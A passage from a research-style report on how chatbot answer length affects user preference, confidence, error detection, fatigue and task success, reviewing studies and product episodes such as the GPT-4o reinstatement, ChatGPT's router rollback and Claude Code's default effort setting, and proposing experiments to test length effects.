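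Arena's voters are also unusual. They chose to visit a site for comparing AI models, and Caoui says they include many researchers, engineers and early adopters. Mathematics and coding made up 21% of the English battles, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT conversations in 2025. This could bias the estimated taste for length in either direction, because enthusiasts may enjoy detail but may also tire of padding sooner than people new to chatbots.

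Changes over time seem to be a smaller problem for choices between two answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, followed votes on pairs of models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of voters who rejected both answers rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, yet in 2024 the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. Growing complaints about a chatbot may therefore reflect rising standards, even when its answers haven't become longer or worse. The study compared whole models, so it doesn't show whether users' taste for length was equally stable.

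Arena's voters pay nothing, so the estimates express their preferences in logits rather than in money or minutes. The University of Chicago's *AI User Preference Research Project* asks people who work with AI to choose between models with stated features and prices. If such a study included typical reading time as a feature, it could estimate how many extra minutes people would spend reading to get a more accurate answer. Where a fact's value to the user is known, researchers could compare that estimate with the 36-minute threshold.

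## Testing satisfaction, understanding and correctness

Votes don't show whether a user understood an answer, noticed its mistakes or went on to do the right thing. Those outcomes need separate tests, because length can improve one and worsen another. A 300-word reply about a tax deadline might please a user who likes detail and make them more confident about the date, even if the date is wrong.

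### Five outcomes

| Outcome | How researchers measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | A choice between two answers | Both answers may be wrong, and the user has already read both |
| Stated satisfaction | A rating after an answer or a session, or a stated wish to stop using the chatbot | Errors the user didn't notice |
| Confidence | The user's estimate of the chance that the answer is right | Whether the confidence is justified |
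| Understanding | Questions about the content, or a restatement from memory | Whether the content was correct |
| Task success | The share of users who end up with the right answer or a working result | The time and effort it took |

Users' confidence in a chatbot's answers means little until researchers compare it with the answers' accuracy. They can check whether average confidence matches the share of answers that are right, and whether users can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives ten answers and seven are right. A user who gives each answer a 90% chance of being right is overconfident by 20 points. A user who says 70% every time has the average exactly right but may still act on a mistake, because they can't tell which three answers are wrong.

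### Preference and overlooked mistakes

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They checked the replies sentence by sentence and found errors in 52% of them and redundant, irrelevant or excess material in 77%. The replies averaged 266 tokens, against 214 for the accepted human answers. Padding was most common in replies to how-to questions (87%) and least common in replies to debugging questions (60%).

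Twelve programmers, most of them students, then judged pairs of answers without being told which one a person had written. They had 20 minutes and could run the code or search the web. On five-point scales, they rated the human answers higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21), conciseness (4.16 against 3.69) and usefulness (4.21 against 3.42). Ratings for comprehensiveness were almost equal. They preferred the human answer about 65% of the time. The human answers were both more concise and more often correct, so the study can't show how much each quality contributed to that preference.

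Ten of the twelve programmers named correctness as a main reason for their choices, yet the group failed to recognize wrong answers 39% of the time. Of the ChatGPT answers they preferred, 77% were wrong. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight test questions incorrectly, so someone picking among its answers at random would have chosen a wrong one about 63% of the time. With so few choices, the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance, but there is no sign that the programmers favored ChatGPT's correct answers over its incorrect ones. Seven of them said that thorough, readable explanations had made wrong answers convincing.

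*An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) made a similar comparison and found a weak correlation (0.26, across 300 responses) between preferring ChatGPT's answer and rating it correct. In one set of 32 pairs, most raters preferred ChatGPT's answer in 25, the opposite of Kabir's result. The study suggests that both answers were often correct, in which case raters would have chosen based on other qualities. GPT-3.5's error rates are out of date, but how people judge fluent answers may have changed much less.

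In *AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex*, Esposito (2025) reports a much stronger preference for brevity. Participants compared unlabeled answers from five AI search tools and preferred the shortest by a wide margin.

| Tool | Words | Sources cited | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otus Web | 113 | 4 | 47% |
| Brave Leo | 237 | 0 | 21% |
| Claude 4 | 195 | 0 | 15% |
| Perplexity | 243 | 10 | 13% |
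| ChatGPT | 466 | 8 | 4% |

These figures deserve very little weight. Esposito founded the company that makes Otus Web. The paper gives the number of participants as "10.000 (est.)", although a researcher who had recorded each person's answers could count them. It mentions several types of question but prints the answers to only one, a request to explain what a well-known archive of scientific papers is. It reports no statistical tests, margins of error or number of judgments per person. Otus Web's score for cognitive load is 0.2, which is below the minimum of the stated 1-to-10 scale.

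The table also doesn't fit Esposito's explanation that people want concise answers with sources. Brave Leo came second without citing any. It beat Claude 4, whose answer was shorter, and Perplexity, whose answer was about as long as Leo's and cited ten sources. The five answers also differed in wording, layout and content, so even sound data couldn't have isolated the effect of length.

### Confidence and the ability to catch errors

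Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, varied the explanation while keeping the model's answer the same. In their second experiment, 179 people each read 40 answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each was right. Every answer had nine explanations, one for each combination of three lengths and three levels of certainty ("not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure"), and each participant saw only one of the nine.

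The median long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the median short one had 24 to 34. The briefest version had about nine words and gave only the answer and the level of certainty.

People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer. The Bayes factor was 25 for long versus short explanations, meaning the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. It was above 100 for short explanations versus the nine-word version.

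The extra text in long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this as the probability that a person gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing. The averages were 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word version, and the Bayes factor favored no difference by about four to one. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78 on the same measure, so they could have warned people about wrong answers much better than the explanations did.

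Stated certainty had a strong effect at every length, so a useful warning takes only a few words. When the researchers reanalyzed the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal probability, people's confidence was closer to the truth and they were better at spotting likely errors. But on the exam questions, where they also gave their own answer, their accuracy didn't improve. They followed the model 82% of the time, and when they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, compared with the model's 39% on the same questions.

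UC Irvine (2025) summarized the study, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, as showing that people generally overestimate the accuracy of AI output. How much they overestimate it depends on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions on which the models ranged from unsure to certain, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Most participants had no specialist knowledge. With a more accurate model, more of the added confidence would be justified.

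A reader without specialist knowledge can still catch an answer that contradicts itself. *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 24 professionals and 15 items adapted from a standard critical-thinking test. GPT-5 wrote a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion for each item. In seven items, the researchers made the conclusion wrong but left the analysis unchanged. Participants judged whether responses were correct. The table shows the estimated share of right judgments. The last row is the average of the two above it, and guessing would give 50%.

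| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response was wrong | 25% | 54% | 31% |
| Response was right | 72% | 81% | 80% |
| Average | 48% | 68% | 55% |

The results are weak evidence for an ideal length, although medium-length responses look best. The seven wrong responses were spread over three length groups, so each figure in the top row comes from only a few items. One or two unusually obvious errors could have produced the higher figure for medium-length responses. The confidence intervals in that row also overlap, at 13% to 42% for short responses and 36% to 71% for medium ones. Friedman and colleagues sorted the responses by length after GPT-5 had written them, so length may also reflect how hard each item was. The longest response had 150 words, which is short for many chatbots.

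The low figures for wrong responses are more informative than the peak. People tended to accept the conclusion even when the analysis above it pointed the other way, though some noticed, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". This kind of error also occurs naturally, as in the 42 responses to easy prompts mentioned earlier. Readers can only catch it if the working is visible, and cutting an answer down to its conclusion would remove that working.

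### Effort over a whole session

Wordiness may be tolerable in one answer and tiresome over a whole session. In a laboratory experiment, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Cues, Cognitive Load, and Social Fatigue*, handed 142 people a faulty digital recorder and asked them to report the problem to a customer-service chatbot. The researchers assigned each person at random to one of four bots, all of which led to the same result. The bots differed in the length of their prepared replies and in "information volume", which measures how varied the nouns and verbs are:

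H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is each word's share of all the nouns and verbs. Text that repeats a few words scores low. A score of 7.3 bits is equivalent to about 158 equally common words, and 6.1 bits to about 69.

| | High information | Low information |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 2,004 words, 7.3 bits | 1,822 words, 6.8 bits |
| Short | 1,212 words, 7.1 bits | 493 words, 6.1 bits |

Long dialogue and high information volume both strengthened participants' wish to stop using such bots. Each participant used only one bot and had to read through its replies to finish the task, so the experiment is closer to daily use than Arena voting is.

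The design doesn't fully separate the two factors. Among the short bots, the high-information version used about two and a half times as many words as the low-information one, so any difference between them could come from length. The setting also favors brevity, because a customer with a broken recorder wants a fix and has little interest in an explanation. But everyone had to talk to the bot for at least four minutes, which limited how much time a short bot could save.

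Wu and colleagues conclude that length and information affect users' wish to stop entirely through mental effort and fatigue. The experiment supports this explanation less firmly than it supports the overall effect. Participants rated their effort, their fatigue and their wish to stop in the same questionnaire, and two of the four effort items asked whether the replies were unclear or ineffective. Someone annoyed with the bot would probably have given bad ratings on all three scales. The team later interviewed 24 of the people who most wanted to stop, which helps explain why they wanted to but doesn't establish how common their reasons are.

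### From the model's score to the user's result

Users may not get the right answer even from a model with a perfect benchmark score, because a benchmark gives the model the complete question and a user may leave something out. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) compared models alone, people alone and people using a model on the same 396 questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. The main study had 650 online workers, who earned a small bonus for each correct answer. The two models were GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

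When the models answered alone in free text, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate on average. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves.

Much of the difference arose in the conversation. Only 34% of conversations resembled a benchmark run, in which the user passes on the question almost word for word, the model answers and the user submits that answer. The researchers examined conversations in which a user got a question wrong that GPT-4o, on its own, had answered correctly 50 times out of 50. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In most of these cases, the user's first real prompt differed from the original question, often because it left out necessary information.

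Users also made up for some of the weaker model's errors. With Llama, they did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%.

A benchmark lead may therefore overstate the benefit to users. In the earlier reading-time example, a four-point lead in accuracy gave a threshold of 36 minutes. If that lead shrank in the same proportion as GPT-4o's did, from 25 points to 9, it would be about 1.4 points and the threshold would rise to roughly 100 minutes. That proportion comes from two 2024 models answering exam questions, so it may not apply to current models. The study also didn't vary answer length. Still, a model that asks for a missing number might help users more than one with a slightly higher score.

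### Signs of difficulty in real conversations

Laboratory tests use tasks that researchers choose, but Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 real conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini. US users had agreed to share their histories from July to October 2025 in return for payment. Roughly 43,100 conversations were about finance and 41,500 about health.

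#### How the researchers detected difficulty

The researchers used two signs. One was a request for clarification that showed trouble with the chatbot's reply, such as "I don't get your answer". A language model that they had trained on labeled messages identified these. The other was a repeated prompt, which a program found by comparing each prompt with all the earlier ones in the conversation. After removing common words, it calculated

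similarity = max(S, J, 0.85 × C).

S compares the two prompts character by character. J is the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both prompts, and C is the number of shared words divided by the number of words in the shorter prompt. A pair of prompts with a score of 0.72 or more counted as a repeat.

Suppose a user asks "Can I deduct mortgage interest?" and later "Can I deduct mortgage interest on a rental?" The prompts share three of their four distinct content words, so J is 0.75. All three content words of the shorter prompt appear in the longer one, so C is 1 and the third term is 0.85. The program would count the second question as a repeat, although the user may have understood the first answer and moved on to a new case. It would also miss a confused user who rephrased the question in entirely different words or gave up.

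#### What went with difficulty

Signs of difficulty varied greatly with the type of task. The table gives odds ratios from the regressions without interaction terms. A value above 1 means that the sign of difficulty was more common when the conversation included that task, with the other measured factors held constant.

| Task | Finance: repeats | Finance: clarification | Health: repeats | Health: clarification |
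|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up a simple fact | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Learning about a subject | 1.80 | 2.57 | 0.99 | 1.31 |
| Comparing options | 1.36 | 1.81 | 1.44 | 0.90 |
| Complex research | 2.13 | 1.28 | 1.71 | 1.22 |

The values of 0.99, 0.90 and 1.22 are not statistically significant. Lookups caused the least trouble throughout. People trying to learn about finance were especially likely to say they hadn't understood.

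Longer replies were associated with fewer repeated prompts in both subjects. The odds ratio was 0.997 for each extra word, so 100 extra words would correspond to about 26% lower odds of a repeat (0.997¹⁰⁰ = 0.74). This doesn't show that lengthening a reply makes it clearer, because the regressions include the average length of the replies but not the number of prompts in the conversation. Conversations with more prompts have more chances to contain a repeat. If quick back-and-forth exchanges have shorter replies and more prompts, they would produce this pattern even when nobody was confused.

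A more varied vocabulary went with fewer repeats when replies were short, but this advantage faded as replies grew longer and disappeared at about 600 words in finance. The same interaction between vocabulary and length appeared in the health conversations, which makes it the study's most dependable finding on style.

For clarification requests in finance, longer replies were associated with less misunderstanding when the ratio of content words to function words was low, and with more when it was high. This is consistent with the idea that extra words help when they explain and hurt when they add more material, but the pattern didn't appear in health. In finance, longer replies were also associated with more misunderstanding when a standard formula rated them as easy to read, so short words and sentences didn't make a long reply easy to follow.

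Formatting had no consistent effect either. Replies with more lists, headings and bold text were associated with more repeated prompts in both subjects, but with fewer clarification requests in health.

Wang and colleagues propose a "conversational complexity budget", in which a reader can cope with one demanding feature if the others are modest. They present this as an interpretation of the results, since the study didn't measure mental effort. They also found that the odds of repeated prompts were about four times as high with Gemini as with ChatGPT. Gemini accounted for only 3% to 4% of the conversations and users had chosen their own chatbot, so this finding can't be used to rank the two.

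The results suggest that developers should test lookups and learning questions separately, because an instruction to be brief could suit lookups but make answers to learning questions worse. They don't establish a universal word limit.

### Running a length experiment

None of these studies gave people the same content at two lengths and then measured all five outcomes. A product team could run such a study with about 120 of its intended users and 24 questions like the ones they ask.

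To prepare the test, a researcher lists the facts that a sufficient answer to each question needs. The researcher then writes a short version of about 80 words, which gives those facts with the answer first, and a long version of about 240 words, which adds the preamble, restatement and repetition that the chatbot usually includes. Someone else checks that both versions contain every fact on the list and no others. For eight of the questions, the researcher puts the same error into both versions. Some errors contradict the working, and others are false statements that an attentive user might question.

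The test uses two sets of twelve questions, with four errors in each set. A computer randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. One group reads the short version of the first set and the long version of the second, and the other group does the reverse. Everyone sees each question once, in random order. The reading takes about 16 minutes at average speed, and the whole session takes perhaps 45.

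Record the time from when the answer appears until the participant clicks to hide it. With the answer hidden, ask them to:

- rate their satisfaction from 1 to 7
- apply the answer to a new case, which tests understanding
- say whether the answer was correct, and how sure they are
- make the decision that the original question was about, which tests task success

At the end of the session, participants see a long and a short answer to each of three new questions side by side and choose the one they prefer. If they choose the long answers but rated the short ones at least as highly earlier in the session, the side-by-side format itself may favor length. That would help explain why people vote for long answers but complain about length.

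The study should score errors caught and false alarms separately, because a reader who rejects every answer catches every error. With 120 people, it would collect 480 judgments of wrong answers at each length. If people catch about 45% of errors, the difference between the two lengths would have a margin of error of roughly 6 points. The study should measure understanding on only the 16 correct answers, which would give 960 responses at each length. If scores are near 85%, the margin would be about 3 points.

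Those margins treat every response as independent, but some people are more careful than others and some errors are more obvious. A mixed-effects logistic regression allows for both:

log-odds(error caught) = a + b × long + person + question,

where "long" is 1 for the long version and 0 for the short one, and b is the effect of length. The same equation works for understanding and task success.

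Before collecting data, the team needs to decide how much understanding it would give up for the time a shorter answer saves, such as 5 points. The shorter answer passes if the whole confidence interval for the loss in understanding is below that limit. Finding "no significant difference" isn't enough, because a small test can easily miss a real loss.

Simulated users can help find unclear questions in a pilot, but they shouldn't replace human participants. Chang and colleagues found that a language model playing the user made too few of the mistakes people make and greatly overestimated how well people would do. Training it on real conversations raised its correlation with people's accuracy on new questions from about 0.4 to about 0.64, which is still too low for simulated users to detect a difference of a few points between two versions of an answer.

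## What users chose in deployed products

Companies that run chatbots can observe people reading answers on their own time and for their own purposes. These users can switch models, change a setting, complain or leave. To isolate the effect of conciseness, a company would have to change the length of the visible answer while keeping the model, tone, wait and price the same. In the best-known cases, companies changed several of these factors at once. The cases still help distinguish a dislike of long answers from a dislike of waiting, paying or losing a familiar model.

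### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT on August 7, 2025, and removed eight older models from its consumer apps, including GPT-4o, until then the default for most users. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that OpenAI gave no notice period. A day later, after protests, chief executive Sam Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and to watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By August 12, all paying users could select it again.

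Many of the protesters wanted a less capable model because they liked its manner. Willison quotes a user who accepted that GPT-5 was built to be stronger at reasoning and coding, but relied on GPT-4o for creative work, emotional nuance and roleplay. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user credited the model's warmth with helping them through anxiety and depression. *ChatGPT won't remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* (Heath, 2025) reports that the strength of this attachment surprised Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

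Short answers were among the protesters' complaints. Tom's Guide describes a Reddit thread, "GPT-5 is horrible", which had 4,600 upvotes and opened with a complaint about "short replies that are insufficient". TechRadar's *ChatGPT users are still fuming about GPT-5’s downgrades* also lists clipped answers among the main complaints, but it quotes the same post, so the two articles are not independent evidence.

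Two studies examined why people campaigned to keep GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) classified 1,482 posts with the hashtag #Keep4o. About 27% described an emotional bond with the model, such as companionship, and 13% described depending on it for work. About a third of the posts described one or both. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers 57,419 posts, of which 40% gave an explicit reason. Of those, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship. This study combines interaction style and response quality in one category, so it can't separate users who missed GPT-4o's tone from users who wanted answers of a different length.

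OpenAI had also added a router that decided which version of GPT-5 most people got. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that many users resented the loss of control. According to VentureBeat, the router was broken at launch and sent prompts to the wrong version. Some people who disliked GPT-5 that week may have been judging one of its weaker versions.

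Later usage figures suggested less demand for GPT-4o than the protests had. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and retired it in February. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) describes the second wave of protests this caused, partly over the newer model's colder personality. Even a tiny share of ChatGPT's users is enough people to protest loudly, since 0.1% of the 700 million weekly users that Willison mentions for August 2025 would be 700,000 people.

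The 0.1% also understates how many people liked the model. Only paying subscribers could open the model selector, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026). If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. By then OpenAI had also worked on the personality of its newer models in response to the protests, so some former protesters may have switched because they got what they wanted. The episode is good evidence that a minority of users will give up capability for a manner they like, but it doesn't suggest they want brevity.

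### The withdrawal of automatic routing

The router was supposed to choose for users between a fast model and a slower one that reasons before answering. On August 10, 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Altman's first figures on its effect. The share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus users from 7% to 24%.

These figures partly measure the router's decisions, so they don't show that users had come to prefer reasoning. The earlier figure of under 1% is also a poor measure of preference, because many free users probably didn't know that a reasoning model existed or when it would help.

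On December 11, OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users and for subscribers to Go, a cheap paid plan. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant, a fast model, unless they selected "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT release notes* that the change was meant to maximize choice.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays two other explanations from a report in *Wired*. An unnamed source said the router had reduced the number of people using ChatGPT each day, because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI said that, based on their feedback, free and Go users preferred the standard chat. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting.

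All of these explanations could be true. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro subscribers. That fits the cost explanation, because those users pay more, and the waiting explanation, because they probably have harder problems and more patience.

The Decoder gives no figure for the fall in daily use, which may have been small. If one in ten of the additional 6% of free users stopped using ChatGPT, daily use among free users would fall by about 0.6%, which would still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

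The case doesn't isolate the effect of conciseness, because switching to a reasoning model changes the wait, the accuracy and the wording together. Someone who left after waiting two minutes might have been happy to read a 600-word answer that appeared immediately.

OpenAI's later adjustments separate the effect of waiting from the choice of model somewhat better, because the model stayed the same. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at the Standard and Light settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It shortened Standard slightly again on February 3 after further testing. GPT-5.2 Thinking is built to reason, so the preference for speed isn't limited to people using the fastest model. OpenAI refers to ongoing experiments, but its release notes don't include the results or how it measured preference.

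The company also shortened the Extended setting by mistake in January and restored it on February 4. Comparing Extended users' behavior before, during and after the mistake would show how people who want depth react to getting less of it.

Since October 2026, GPT-6 has been able to start answering while it is still thinking and add findings later. If people left because of the wait, this should keep more of them, even when the final answer is longer.

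### Claude Code's default effort

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, pushed the company to have the model reason more. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company set the default effort for Claude Opus 4.6 to high in February 2026, which gave the model more time to think. Some users then found that it thought for so long that the program seemed frozen.

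In Anthropic's tests, medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The company made medium the default in Claude Code on March 4 and explained why in the program. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, the company reversed the change, which it called the wrong tradeoff. Users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks.

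This is a cleaner test of speed against capability than the router case, because Anthropic kept the same models and changed how long they thought. However, from March 26, a bug also made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning in some sessions, so the agent seemed forgetful and repetitive. Complaints from the last 12 days before the reversal could be about the bug or the change in thinking time. An instruction to limit the number of words came only on April 16, so it did not affect the decision.

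It is hard to know why most users kept medium effort. They may have been satisfied with it, or they may not have thought about the setting. Anthropic could have learned more by asking a random sample of users to choose between the two levels, with no default.

The two companies' users could have reacted differently because their tasks differed, even if they disliked waiting equally. Suppose higher effort adds two minutes to each task and prevents an error in one task out of fifty. By the same break-even calculation as for reading time, the wait is worthwhile if an error wastes more than 2 ÷ 0.02 = 100 minutes. A programmer can easily lose that much time to a hidden bug, but someone checking a simple fact cannot. The programmer can also do something else while waiting.

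The effort setting mainly controls hidden reasoning, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the visible answers changed in length. Users who ask for higher effort may still want a two-sentence summary at the end.

### What developers buy

Developers who connect their software directly to AI models pay for what they use and can switch models fairly easily, so their choices give some evidence of how much a higher benchmark score is worth to them.

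In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) followed daily use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, from January to April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark without extended reasoning, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most used model in two popular coding apps, with Gemini second. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had qualities that benchmarks miss, or that its brand and its integration with coding tools kept users loyal.

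The comparison favors Claude because Gemini 2.5 Pro had been out for less than three weeks when the data ended. At first, developers had only a free version that limited the number of requests.

Fradkin and three co-authors extended the analysis to December 2025 in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*. They gave every token the index score of the model that processed it. The best available model scored above 0.7, but models scoring about 0.6 or less processed 90% of tokens. Average scores were 0.51 for programming, 0.47 for science, 0.37 for trivia and 0.32 for translation. Developers therefore used weaker models for tasks that were probably easier.

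Price accounts for some of this. Models that scored 0.1 higher cost about 48% more, and a company with millions of short texts to translate would need a good reason to pay that. But price and benchmark scores together don't explain developers' choices. Open models, which anyone can download and run, cost about 87% less than closed ones with the same score, yet they processed only about a quarter of the tokens by December. Buyers may have valued better support, a trusted brand or abilities that the index doesn't measure.

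Claude 4 Sonnet launched at nearly the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and scored higher. It immediately took over much of the older model's use, but demand for the older model remained substantial. The researchers conclude that the two models differ in ways that public benchmarks don't capture. Inertia is at least as plausible an explanation, because developers have to retest their products when they switch models. On Microsoft's Azure cloud service, more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others gave one model over 90% of their use.

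Developers want more capability when they can afford it. The median score rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025. *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, by asator, quotes the journal version of the study, which describes firms upgrading to more capable models as prices fall.

#### Waiting and paying for the same model

Several companies on OpenRouter run the same open models at different speeds and prices, so its data also show how waiting affects use of the same model. In the researchers' preferred regression, doubling the wait for the first token corresponds to about 9% fewer tokens, compared with about 54% fewer for doubling the price.

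These estimates don't transfer directly to a chatbot. OpenRouter's software picks the provider for many requests, partly on price, so the estimates may partly reflect how that software routes requests. Delay probably also matters more when a person is waiting for a reply than when a program is processing documents overnight.

#### Tokens as a measure of popularity

Measuring use by tokens could make a wordy model look more popular than it is. On OpenRouter the effect was small, because most tokens were in the prompts. In Fradkin's data from early 2025, the average model processed 734 million prompt tokens a day and wrote 55 million, or 7% of the total. If a model's answers doubled in length, its measured use would rise by about 7%, plus a little more when those answers became part of later prompts.

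These data don't measure conciseness, and about half of recent use was for programming, which often produces code. The data support choosing a lower-scoring model for easy tasks, mainly because it costs less.

### Everyday tasks and the strongest model

Chatbot subscribers don't pay separately for each answer, so price matters less when they choose between models included in their plan. Mowshowitz (2026), a heavy user who writes about AI, compares two such models in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. Mowshowitz expects that Claude Fable 5.2 won't be noticeably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. Fable is for difficult, complex or long tasks, while Opus remains Mowshowitz's default.

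Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic gives developers similar advice. It recommends Opus 5.5 at medium effort for most tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 at low or medium effort when a person is waiting for the reply. The advice is fairly credible because it directs many customers away from Anthropic's most capable generally available model, although the company may also want to save computing capacity.

This is one writer's judgment, but it fits the near-tie between Opus models and Fable 5.2 in Arena's votes. Mowshowitz prefers Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 for editing because it does that job better, and runs it at maximum effort unless in a hurry, so the preference isn't for brevity or speed. The model with the higher overall score can therefore be worse at a particular task for reasons other than length.

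### Complaints about length in both directions

Some users complain that answers have become too short. One Gemini user objected that the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and the September version of Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote much less than the March version of Pro. The newer versions no longer critiqued the user's work in depth, even when asked for a detailed explanation. The user accepted that some people dislike long responses and asked for a setting to control verbosity. Another user had complained earlier that Gemini 1.5 Pro shortened its code by replacing parts of it with comments.

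OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list changes in 2026 meant to make its fast models more direct and concise. In February, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant to put the most important information first more reliably. In March, it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant, citing user feedback and adding that such problems "don't always show up in benchmarks". Two weeks later, it cut back on teasers such as "If you want…", and in May it reduced the number of overly long answers from GPT-5.5 Instant.

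Most of these changes make answers more direct rather than shorter. A user who wants a detailed critique may also want the main criticism first, so a company can often satisfy both groups by removing preamble and teasers before cutting any content.

#### Why complaints are a poor guide to how many people agree

The mix of complaints depends on how many people hold each preference and on how likely each group is to complain. If p is the share of users who prefer shorter answers, the share of length complaints that ask for shorter answers is

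p × c₁ / (p × c₁ + (1 − p) × c₂),

where c₁ is the chance that someone in this group complains and c₂ is the chance for everyone else.

Suppose again that a chatbot has a million users, 9% of whom prefer shorter answers than the long ones it writes. If 1 in 100 of those 90,000 users complains about the length, that makes 900 complaints. If only 1 in 10,000 of the other 910,000 users complains that the answers are too short, that makes 91. About 91% of the complaints then come from the 9% of users who prefer shorter answers.

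If the company shortened all its answers and the complaint rates swapped, it would receive about 9,100 complaints that the answers were too short and 9 that they were too long. So complaints depend heavily on the current default length.

People also complain more when a company takes away something they are used to. Many #Keep4o users had spent time learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it, and they lost that effort along with the model. Both #Keep4o studies used samples from the campaign itself, so the 27% that described an emotional bond is a share of those posts, not of ChatGPT users in general.

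Upvotes have the same weakness. The 10,000 upvotes for the post about GPT-4o's warmth equal about 0.001% of ChatGPT's weekly users at the time. Most other users probably never saw the post, so their silence isn't evidence that they disagreed.

Complaints are more useful for finding faults than for counting preferences. Anthropic's tests and its employees' use of Claude Code didn't at first reproduce the problems that users described. The company says users who sent specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the problems.

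### Stronger measures of use

Records of what all users do avoid the problem that only some people complain. Each measure still needs careful interpretation.

| Measure | What it can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who change a setting and keep the change | A preference strong enough to act on | Most people may never open the settings |
| Share who press a button to stop the thinking | Impatience with the wait | It says little about the length of the answer |
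| Requests to shorten or expand an answer | Whether the length suited the question | Some users give up without asking |
| Messages per user | How much people use the product | Short answers may lead to more follow-up questions |
| Share of users who return after a month | Whether people still find the product worth using | Price, habit and rival products also matter |

Since December 2025, ChatGPT has had separate controls for warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emoji, but none of them directly sets the length of an answer. Adding a length control would show how many people want shorter or longer answers enough to ask for them, especially if the company asked a random sample of users to choose a setting.

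A randomized experiment would be better still. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* describes randomly giving some users access to a model as the ideal way to measure substitution between models. To test the effect of answer length, a company would give everyone the same model with the same reasoning effort and randomly assign each user to shorter or longer visible answers. Assigning users rather than individual messages would give each person time to get used to one style. Both versions should start appearing after the same delay.

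The company also has to check that only the length changed. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it. The update was meant to improve response length, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected an increase in content flags.

A rough formula gives the number of users needed in each group:

n = 16 × r × (1 − r) / d²,

where r is the share of users who normally return after a month and d is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If 60% of users return and the company wants to detect a change of one percentage point, it needs 16 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.01² = 38,400 users per group. A large chatbot company could run such a test easily, but a small one could detect only bigger effects.

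The average result could hide a benefit to a minority. Suppose shorter answers raise the return rate by five points among the 9% of users who prefer them and lower it by one point among everyone else. The overall rate would fall by about half a point, and the company would reject the shorter version even though it helped that 9%. The company should also compare results by type of question and by any length preference users stated before the test.

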